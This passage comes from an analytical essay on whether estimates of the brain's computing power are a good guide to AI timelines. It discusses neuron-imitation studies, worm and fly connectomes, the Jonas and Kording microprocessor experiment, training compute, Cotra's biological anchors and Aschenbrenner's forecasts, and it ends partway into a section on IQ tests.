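- **Matching its performance in a brain-like way.** Somebody then has to decide how brain-like the method must be, and Bostrom and Sandberg's table shows how much depends on that decision.
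- **Matching its performance with a system that people could actually find.** This number depends on engineers and their training methods as well as on the brain, so it can change while the brain stays the same.
- **Having the same rating as a manufactured computer.** A chip has a rating in FLOP/s because its makers designed it to perform FLOPs. Nobody designed the brain to perform them, so the comparison needs a further rule for translating one into the other.

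The V100 chip shows how inaccurate it can be to estimate computing power by counting parts. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10^14. Counting spikes and synapses could similarly overstate the brain's computing power, or understate it if important computation happens at a smaller scale.

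Carlsmith is unsure what Moravec and Kurzweil meant by the brain's computing power, though he sees some evidence that they meant the computing power needed to match the brain's performance by any method. Kurzweil used more than one meaning, since he gave separate figures for matching what a brain does and for copying a particular person.

### Agreement among estimates

Carlsmith lists nine estimates, published between 1989 and 2017, that multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate. They include Bostrom's estimate and Kurzweil's from 1999. The estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. All nine assume that spikes through synapses are the right thing to count, and their agreement on this doesn't show that it is true. If it is false, all nine are wrong, so they are not nine separate pieces of evidence.

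Carlsmith's mechanistic range overlaps with the visual-cortex and communication estimates. Agreement between different methods should count for more, but the visual-cortex range depends on the two values he made up. AI Impacts' communication estimate and the mechanistic estimate both start by counting spikes through synapses, so an error in the firing rate would push both in the same direction, and they could still agree.

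### When "enough" is all a forecaster needs

A defender of brain-based proxies can reply that forecasters don't need a unique equivalent. They can use an amount of computing power that is known to be enough, even if they don't know the minimum. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, then a machine that runs at that speed but doesn't match a brain must lack something other than arithmetic speed.

Even crude estimates can help show whether any computer is fast enough to run a human-level system. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough, within a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. By his figures, a V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would have supplied 10^15. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10^17, which exceeded the top of his range. The four orders of magnitude of uncertainty therefore no longer affected whether a fast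 enough computer existed. Carlsmith stressed that creating a human-level system was a separate and possibly much harder problem.

An upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain can show that computers are fast enough, but not that they are too slow. Dettmers used his estimate of 10^21 as a minimum, to argue that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. To support that, he would have had to rule out every way of doing the brain's work with less computation, and no count of what goes on inside neurons, however accurate, can do so. Similarly, if Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates for the brain are sound, computers would be fast enough by the dates they gave, but slower computers might have been enough years earlier.

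## Does neuroscience know enough to say what should be counted?

Every estimate of the brain's computing power leaves out some biological details, and it is high enough only if those details don't affect what a brain can do. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues surveyed attempts to copy brains in software in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) and concluded that nobody yet knows which details a faithful copy needs. Forecasters might not need to know this if the missing details take little computing or if a machine can do the brain's work another way.

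### What the simple picture leaves out

In the textbook account, a neuron receives signals through its synapses, most of which are on its dendrites. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the cell's voltage. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike down its output fibre, the axon, which releases chemicals that change the voltage of other neurons. On this account, a modeller needs only the connections, their strengths and a rule for adding up the inputs, so it makes sense to estimate the brain's computing power by counting spikes and synapses.

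Real brains are more complicated in several ways:

- Dendrites do more than add. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can amplify each other, so a single neuron may do the work of a small network.
- Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how whole groups of neurons respond. The worm *C. elegans* alone has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules whose effects take anything from seconds to hours.
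- Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, also influence signalling, but neuroscientists don't know how much this matters.
- Plasticity, the change in connections with experience, happens over seconds, days and years. A model with fixed connections can't learn.

Slow processes may not add many FLOP/s. A program has to update a neuron's voltage many times a second but could update a hormone's level far less often, so Carlsmith's guess that other kinds of signalling add little is reasonable. But a process can be essential even if simulating it takes little computing power. A model without neuromodulators might need nearly as much computing power as a complete one and still be unable to get hungry or sleepy.

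### Imitating a single neuron

Dendrites could change the estimates more, because they work about as fast as spikes. Researchers can measure how much computing dendrites do by training an artificial neural network to imitate a neuron and seeing how large the network has to be. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes an early result from 2003, when Poirazi and Mel found that predicting the output of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cortex, took at least two layers of artificial units.

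Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron would respond to varied inputs. A good match took between five and eight layers. When they removed the model neuron's NMDA receptors, which let neighbouring inputs boost one another, a network with a single layer between input and output was enough, so the depth of network needed to match a neuron can depend on one type of receptor.

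The seven-layer version had 9.2 million adjustable parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. A program that used each parameter for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond would need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to imitate the neuron. Imitating 10^11 such neurons would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range.

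That total is a poor estimate for the brain. Most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each, not large pyramidal cells. The size of the network also depends on how its builders set it up. *Parallel functional architectures* describes a similar network that had only four layers but 31 million parameters, because it used finer time steps. A network that learned from examples may also be much larger than the smallest program that would do the same job.

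The true figure could also be higher than the rat-based research suggests. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares networks trained to imitate computer models of a human neuron and a rat neuron. The networks predicted the human neuron less accurately at every depth tested, probably because it has larger, more branched dendrites and its NMDA receptors have stronger effects.

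### Testing the methods on a computer chip

Neuroscientists hope to find out which details matter by collecting more data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's usual methods on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. This chip ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical one ran Atari's early games console. Another team had photographed the chip, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording therefore had a perfect wiring diagram and perfect recordings. As the chip's "behaviours", they used the start-up of the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

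First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors prevented all three games from starting, and disabling any one of 1,565 made no difference. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game from starting. These transistors perform simple functions, such as helping to add numbers, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have concluded that some of them were specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

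Other methods also gave misleading or shallow results. Some transistors switched on more often after the screen had shown a pixel of a certain brightness, though the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. When they averaged the activity over small areas of the chip, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computing. An analysis of all 3,510 transistors together picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but didn't reveal how the chip carries out instructions.

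Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ greatly from processors, and say that disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Their experiment shows that standard methods can find plenty of structure in a system without explaining how it works, though it doesn't show that brains are impossible to understand. This is a problem for anyone who wants to count a brain's operations. The chip's rhythms and its additions both appear in the recordings, and only someone who already understands the chip would know to count the additions.

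### Wiring diagrams and working models

The simulator could run the chip from its wiring diagram because engineers knew what each transistor does. Neuroscientists have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for a few small animals, but they know much less about what each neuron and synapse does.

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons by the usual count. White and colleagues published its connectome, the map of connections between its neurons, in 1986 after 15 years' work, using electron-microscope images of several worms. By late 2025, still no program reproduced everything the worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one of the most ambitious attempts, BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates 136 of the neurons in a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Zhao's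 team checked its models of five neurons against electrical recordings and derived the settings for the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. BAAIWorm doesn't reproduce the worm's other behaviours, and no simulation of the worm yet includes the signalling molecules called neuropeptides.

The missing chemistry matters even in an animal this small. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one by one and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

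Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms instead of modelling the biology. The best networks could predict about 20 seconds of activity, without modelling the worm's senses or behaviour. Predicting around two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, if accuracy kept improving with data at the same rate.

Fruit flies have hundreds of times as many neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, was published in September 2026 and covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

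A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong or fast those synapses are, or how each neuron responds to its inputs (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). In 2024 Shiu and colleagues modeled the fly's whole brain without most of this information. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant. The model still predicted which neurons respond to certain sensations and identified pathways for feeding and grooming. That year Lappalainen and colleagues also used wiring to model the fly's visual system, and their predictions matched real recordings across dozens of experiments.

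These results are the best evidence here that a model can leave out much of a brain's detail and still capture some of what it does. But they may not carry over to people. Mineault notes that wiring largely determines function in flies, whose brains are very similar to one another, whereas function in the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning.

In March 2026 the head of the start-up Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company had connected Shiu's model to a virtual body, and its video showed a fly walking towards food, grooming itself and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. Every 15 milliseconds, the program activates sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body. It passes these commands to separate software that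 had already been trained to move like a fly. The team set by hand how strongly the neurons affect movement, and the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that much the same video could have come from a simple script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The brain model may be doing something fly-like internally, but the video can't show that. Mineault makes a similar criticism of the demonstrations that followed the release of the male connectome. In one, a virtual fly played the video game *Beat Saber*, but the demonstration's creator said the fly had overtrained on a single track and couldn't play others.

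In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain. The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is 0.2 percent of the brain's volume, and people had checked only a small fraction of the neurons by late 2025. Researchers have also run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but they used simplified neurons and aimed only to test whether the hardware could handle the load.

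*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. Jonas and Kording doubted that even unlimited data would be enough to understand a brain. Both can be right, because engineers with enough data about every part might run a copy of a brain without understanding it, just as someone could run the 6502 processor from its transistors. But to say how much of the copy they could safely leave out, they would have to understand it or remove parts and see what stopped working.

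### Ten bits or a billion?

Estimates of human information processing are far smaller when based on behaviour than when based on neurons. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister surveyed activities including typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people handle about 10 bits of relevant information a second. They estimate that the senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, a hundred million times as much.

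The lower figure measures how much a person reduces uncertainty about a task's outcome each second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that a typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text. Pressing the same key harder doesn't count, and neither does blinking. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so someone typing ten characters a second produces about 10 bits a second.

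Bostrom calculated that 2.5 × 10^17 bits a second pass through the brain's synapses. Zheng and Meister's two figures are also in bits a second, but they measure information in the senses and in behaviour, so the three figures span 16 orders of magnitude. None of them measures how much computation thinking requires. For example, a chess player who chooses among 32 legal moves conveys five bits, whether the choice took a moment or an hour.

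### How fast is neuroscience advancing?

If understanding of the brain grew quickly enough, these gaps would soon close. Kurzweil's 2001 essay, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), predicted that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disagreed in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), arguing that brain research runs into a "complexity brake". They argued that the more closely scientists look, the more variation they find among neurons, so further understanding gets harder.

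AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines the rest of the case. Human-level AI needs software, which people could develop by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought science would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain well enough by 2045. AI companies have since made most of their progress by building from scratch.

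In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suggested, because its design has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concern the brain. That is less than many software systems contain. He argued that the brain can still have 100 trillion connections because it repeats the same patterns many times.

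The genome limits how much inborn design the brain can have, but a short design can still be hard to work out. The wiring diagram of the 6502 chip would fit into roughly 20,000 bytes, about a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain, yet standard methods failed to reveal how it works. The genome also doesn't contain what a person learns. Kurzweil's point about repetition is stronger, since researchers who understood one repeated circuit would understand a large part of the cortex, though they would still need to understand that first circuit.

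Progress in collecting data has been exponential, as Kurzweil said, but slower than he thought. In 2005 he reported a yearly doubling for brain scanners and databases, which would mean a thousandfold increase in a decade. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that researchers' ability to acquire data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, doubling every 4.3 years. The cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, halving roughly every five years.

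These figures measure data, and nobody has a comparable measure of understanding, so Kurzweil's claim and the complexity brake are both hard to test. The slow progress in forty years of work on the worm may support Allen and Greaves, but it may also be due partly to a small effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and for much of those forty years researchers lacked the tools to record many neurons at once. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the research institute that Allen founded, now describes human brain emulation as a matter of when, not if, but "likely a few decades away".

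### Copying what the brain does

Defenders of brain-based proxies have a good answer to much of this, because engineers can copy what an organ does without copying how it does it. An artificial pancreas, for example, regulates blood sugar in people with diabetes using a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that calculates the insulin dose, without simulating any pancreatic cells.

It can do so because physiologists know what the relevant cells are for. They can state the target range for blood sugar and measure whether the device keeps blood sugar within it. They also know that the device doesn't make digestive enzymes, as a real pancreas does, and nobody expects it to.

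The retina's function is the easiest to specify in the brain's visual system, because researchers can control the light that enters it, record the signals that leave it, and test whether a program produces the same signals. Even so, Moravec missed some of the retina's functions when he estimated its computing power. Jonas and Kording point out that for most of the cortex, neuroscientists don't know how a region's outputs depend on its inputs, and specialists disagree about where one region ends and the next begins. An engineer replacing a piece of cortex would therefore not know what the replacement had to do, let alone how many FLOP/s it would need.

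A defender could instead compare the machine with the whole person. The machine would then have to do what people do, such as hold a conversation, prove a theorem or run a business, regardless of how the cortex does these things. But this comparison would require a list of tasks, which cannot be derived from a connectome or a count of spikes.

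## Does matching the brain's computing power mean matching its abilities?

Even if neuroscientists agreed on a figure for the brain's computing power, a machine that matched it might not have a person's abilities. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. Ten graphics chips would have supplied that much in 2020, but no machine on sale that year could match a person's abilities.

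Kurzweil expected a machine with as much computing power as a person to outperform the person, because it would always run at full capacity and could share its memories and skills with other machines. AI Impacts replies that a machine can have some advantages over people without being better overall. A machine may also lack something that people have. Early forecasters called the missing part "software", but much of it turned out to be more computing power, used for a different purpose.

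### Running, training and efficiency

Kurzweil's charts compare the calculations per second that $1,000 buys with a single figure for the brain. At least three quantities affect whether a computer can do what a person does:

- the computing power needed to run a finished system, in operations per second, which is what the brain-based proxies estimate
- the computation needed to train the system, which is a total number of operations (FLOPs) and not a rate
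- the efficiency of its algorithms, meaning how much ability engineers get from each operation.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, shows how much the computing power needed to run a model can differ from the computation needed to train it. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable parameters and performs about two operations with each of them to produce one token, a word or part of a word. Producing ten tokens a second therefore takes about 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Training it took about 10^23 operations, according to the writer Scott Alexander in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). A computer just fast enough to run GPT-3 at that speed would have needed about 900 years to train it.

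People need training too. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 operations in thirty years, and Carlsmith's full range of estimates for the brain gives 10^22 to 10^26. The number of operations used to train GPT-3 falls inside that range, yet GPT-3 could do only a small part of what a thirty-year-old can. One explanation is that evolution had already done some of the thirty-year-old's training. Another is that the brain learns more from each operation.

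No single amount of computing power is required for a given level of ability. Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed standard by a factor of 44. A model that works longer on each question can also match one that had more training.

### Kurzweil's defence

In response to doubts about his estimate of the brain's computing power, Kurzweil wrote that if it was too low by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity would arrive only about eight years late. An error of a factor of a million, he wrote, would delay it by about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by about twenty-one.

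A thousandfold increase in computing power per dollar is ten doublings, which take ten years at one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil gave in 2005. He got eight years because he assumed that the doubling time was shrinking, so in his projection each further thousandfold increase takes less time than the one before.

| Error in the brain figure | Kurzweil's delay | Steady doubling every 12 months | Steady doubling every 16 months |
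|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1,000,000 | 15 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| 1,000,000,000 | 21 years | 30 years | 40 years |

The last column uses the doubling time Kurzweil reported in 2024, which nearly doubles his longest delay. Even so, this is a good reply to much of the neuroscience. Imitating every neuron with the large networks that Beniaguev and colleagues trained would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 200,000 times Kurzweil's 10^16. If computing power doubles every sixteen months, that would delay the hardware by about 23 years. An error of that size is tolerable when asking whether human-level AI is likely this century, but it matters much more for a predicted date as near as 2029.

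The defence also assumes that the growth continues. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking his trends by leaving out the many technologies that didn't grow exponentially. This weakens his general law of accelerating returns, but computing has kept growing exponentially, if more slowly than he expected.

The assumption about software is harder to defend. The calculation limits the delay only if computing power is what's missing. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) suggests that some problems get exponentially harder as people work on them, and gives speech recognition as an example. Suppose each small improvement takes ten times as much computation as the last. If computing power doubles every year, it grows tenfold every 3.3 years, enough for one more improvement. Progress is then steady rather than explosive, and predicting a date requires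 knowing how many more improvements are needed, which can't be worked out from an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

### The hardware dates

The forecasts of when supercomputers would reach a given speed were good. The speeds in this table are from the standard Linpack test, which uses 64-bit numbers.

| FLOP/s | Forecast | First machine to reach it | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004–2008 (Bostrom) | BlueGene/L, 2005 | Driverless cars finish a 132-mile desert course |
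| 10^16 | Early 2010s (Kurzweil) | K computer, 2011 | IBM's Watson beats champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 10^17 | 2015–2024 (Bostrom) | Summit, 2018 | GPT-2 writes coherent paragraphs a year later |

The speed of the fastest computer doubled about every fifteen months between December 1997, Bostrom's starting point, and the arrival of the Summit supercomputer. He had assumed doubling times of twelve and eighteen months.

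Cheap hardware did less well, but how much less depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and none of the early forecasters said what precision a brain works at. Nvidia launched its RTX 5080 graphics card at $999 in January 2025. The card can perform about 5.6 × 10^13 operations a second with 32-bit numbers, and up to 1.8 × 10^15 with four-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen different values but are often precise enough for neural networks. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 operations a second by about 2020, with the help of specialised chips, and the card falls short of that by a factor of between 6 and 180. Moravec expected 10^14 for about $1,000 in the 2020s. The card easily exceeds that with four-bit numbers, but reaches only a little over half of it with 32-bit numbers.

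Computers reached some estimates of the brain's computing power without matching its abilities. Watson ran at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to Moravec's figure for a brain, but could do little besides answer quiz questions. By 2018 the fastest computer had passed all the early estimates except Kurzweil's for copying a particular person, yet the best language models of the time struggled to stay on one subject for a page. By February 2026, according to Alexander, AI systems could do tasks that take people hours and were close to doing a full day's work. By the end of the year they could often do software tasks that take people a day or more.

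The hardware forecasts were accurate because the trend in computing power continued. They are predictions about computers, so they would have been just as accurate if the brain's true computing power were a thousand times higher. To test whether computing power is a good proxy for ability, we would have to check whether human abilities appeared in machines when computers matched the brain's computing power, or a fixed time afterwards.

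Moravec's forecast does best on this test. His date was for cheap machines, not supercomputers, and the 2020s did bring both cheap hardware and a rapid widening of what AI can do. But the match would look about as good if his estimate of the brain's computing power were off by a factor of ten in either direction. Kurzweil's date of 2029 may also turn out to be close, but his estimate for the brain would explain little of that success, because he has since cut it a hundredfold without moving the date. In 2010 he rated his predictions overall as 86 percent accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

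### Elephants and large heads

Comparisons among people offer only weak evidence that a brain's computing power determines its ability. In 2015 the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and his colleagues combined dozens of studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. In the notes to his 2005 book, Kurzweil himself cites research at the University of California, Irvine, which found that the amount of grey matter in particular regions was more closely related to IQ than overall brain size.

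This is weaker evidence against the proxy than it looks. Healthy adult brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, while the forecasters were comparing machines that differ by factors of thousands. An effect that is small across human brains could be large across that much wider range. Volume is also only a rough guide to how much computing a brain does.

Elephants are a harder case. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. One of Kurzweil's methods allows 10^4 calculations a second for each neuron, which gives an elephant about 2.6 × 10^15 calculations a second and a person slightly less than 10^15. By that method, a computer that matched an elephant would be well past human level.

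Nearly 98 percent of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. People have more neurons in the cortex, about 16 billion to the elephant's 5.6 billion. Someone defending neuron counts as a measure of ability can compare cortexes instead, and that may well be the better comparison. But the defender is choosing it because it ranks people first, so the ranking can't count as evidence that neuron counts measure ability. Counting only cortical neurons also means abandoning the whole-brain totals that all the early forecasters used.

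### Better models without much more computation

AI developers can compare systems whose computation they know exactly. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published such a comparison in the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the post. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so most of these much more capable Claude models took less than five times as much computation to train as GPT-4 did.

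Outsiders tended to guess higher. Willison (2025) quotes a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who said Anthropic contacted him after he wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet to say that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used around 10^27 FLOP for its Mythos model. Kaplan's statement covers only most models, so it doesn't show whether Greenblatt is right.

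Kaplan also looked at how training affects ability. Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and measure its errors as a "loss", where lower is better. Many then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with ability scores from a single scale built from AI benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
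|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3.

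These figures separate ability from skill at predicting text, but not quite from computing power. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, and researchers need a great deal of it to try out new algorithms. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

OpenAI couldn't predict what its models would be able to do, even from precise measurements of their loss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has listed which abilities appeared at which level of loss. A model could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, usefully reason in steps at 0.91, and begin to answer long-standing questions in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki said that none of this was obvious in advance, and that he doesn't know what will appear at the next level. A forecaster who knows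 only the brain's FLOP/s has far less information than OpenAI, which had a smooth loss curve and direct access to the systems on it.

### Biological anchors

The most thorough successor to the old charts distinguished the computation needed to train a system from that needed to run it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody would be able to afford the computation to train a system that could transform the economy, roughly what others mean by AGI. She estimated the computation required in several ways, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. For some, she started from the brain's computing power and worked out how much training a system of that size would need. This depended on how long the system had to act before its performance could be judged, since training takes far more computation if each lesson lasts a year instead of a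 second. Another anchor was the total computation done by animal brains throughout evolution.

Cotra then projected how fast "effective" computation would grow, counting both larger training runs and better algorithms. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Alexander reviews what went wrong, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox and data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3. She had started from the image-recognition result of 1.7 times a year and lowered it because progress on a narrow benchmark might overstate progress in general. She also said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

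Epoch's figure is an estimate. As Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains, the group makes such estimates by comparing models' scores with their training computation and using statistics to work out how much of the improvement came from each source.

In total, effective computation grew 10.7 times a year, rather than the 3.6 times implied by Cotra's assumptions. Alexander puts the growth needed at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. A thousandfold error in the amount of training required would move the date by only five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Kurzweil was right that an inaccurate estimate of the brain's computing power has a limited effect on the date when growth is fast, but he didn't mention that the date depends heavily on the growth rate.

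Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had attacked the whole approach in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that a brain's power use can't tell us how much power AGI would need, and he thought the same was true of computation. He also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought either existing methods would produce it quickly or researchers would find better ones before the 2050s.

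Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, used the report differently, arguing in 2021 that biological anchors were for bounding the date of AGI rather than pinpointing it. If brute-force training would probably work by some year, he reasoned, cleverer methods could only make AGI arrive sooner. This is a reasonable way to use such an estimate, and an early arrival wouldn't refute it. But the bound doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, and it still depends on the assumption that known methods will produce AGI given enough computation.

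Alexander thinks the anchors turned out not to matter much. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one based on a human brain with lessons lasting hours to days barely changes the result. Crox found that Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model gives a date of 2030 when it uses Epoch's growth rates.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. If five guesses in a chain are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is usually within a factor of five. But the errors don't cancel this way if one of the guesses has no connection with the thing being estimated. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolutionary anchor comes from nematode worms, which have no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved. The essay argues that if a method includes such a number, readers should doubt its other numbers too.

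The two sides also disagree about what changed around 2024, when developers found that models did much better if they could work for longer on each answer. Alexander thinks this changed a trend that Cotra wasn't measuring. According to the reply, it was the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, because it altered how ability grows with computation.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about method, since nobody has shown that the brain's computation determines how much machines need. But Cotra's date was late because of her estimate of algorithmic progress. A better estimate would have moved the date many years earlier, while her projection of hardware and spending held up well. The corrected date of 2030 doesn't yet show that the anchors work, because Crox used growth rates that nobody knew in 2020 and there is no AGI to check the date against.

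### From preschooler to high-schooler

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI models with schoolchildren rather than with the brain. His chart of effective computation in *Situational Awareness* (2024) labels GPT-2, from 2019, a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 a "smart high schooler". He estimated that larger training runs and better algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude of effective computation a year, and he added gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or reason step by step before answering. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027 could plausibly produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher.

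His chart has an advantage over Kurzweil's because it starts from what machines have done with a given amount of computation. It has also been right about the direction of progress, as models have gone far beyond high-school mathematics, but computation has grown more slowly than it projected. At the chart's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, training runs would have become more than fifty times larger in the three and a half years after GPT-4. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4, and better algorithms and further training made up the difference.

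The forecast's weakness is its use of school ages. Children go through these stages in order, and a high-school student can do almost everything a preschooler can. GPT-4 did well on the examination that American lawyers must pass, yet it made mistakes about everyday objects that a small child wouldn't make. A school age that fits some of its abilities is therefore badly wrong for others. The forecast of "another jump as big as the last one" also requires steps with sizes that can be compared, but school ages give only an order. Aschenbrenner could put numbers on effective computation, but he relied on impressions to match school ages to it.

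## What does an IQ score measure?

Aschenbrenner relied on impressions when he matched AI models to school ages. Psychologists have spent more than a century trying to replace such impressions with tests, and the intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the best-known result. Before we use IQ as a proxy for general intelligence in machines, we need to know what it measures in people.

### From answers to a score

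The Wechsler scales, named after the psychologist David Wechsler, have been the world's most popular IQ tests for more than half a century. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, describe the latest version for adults. It has 20 subtests, and seven of them determine the overall IQ:

- Vocabulary: say what words mean.
- Similarities: explain what two things have in common.
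- Block Design: arrange coloured blocks to copy a pattern.
- Matrix Reasoning: choose the piece that completes a visual pattern.
- Figure Weights: choose the shapes that balance a pair of scales.
- Digit Sequencing: listen to some digits and repeat them in numerical order.
- Coding: copy the symbols that go with a row of numbers, against the clock.

Each subtest depends partly on something other than general ability. Vocabulary favours people who read a lot, and Coding favours people with quick hands. Combining varied subtests makes the total depend less on any one of these advantages.

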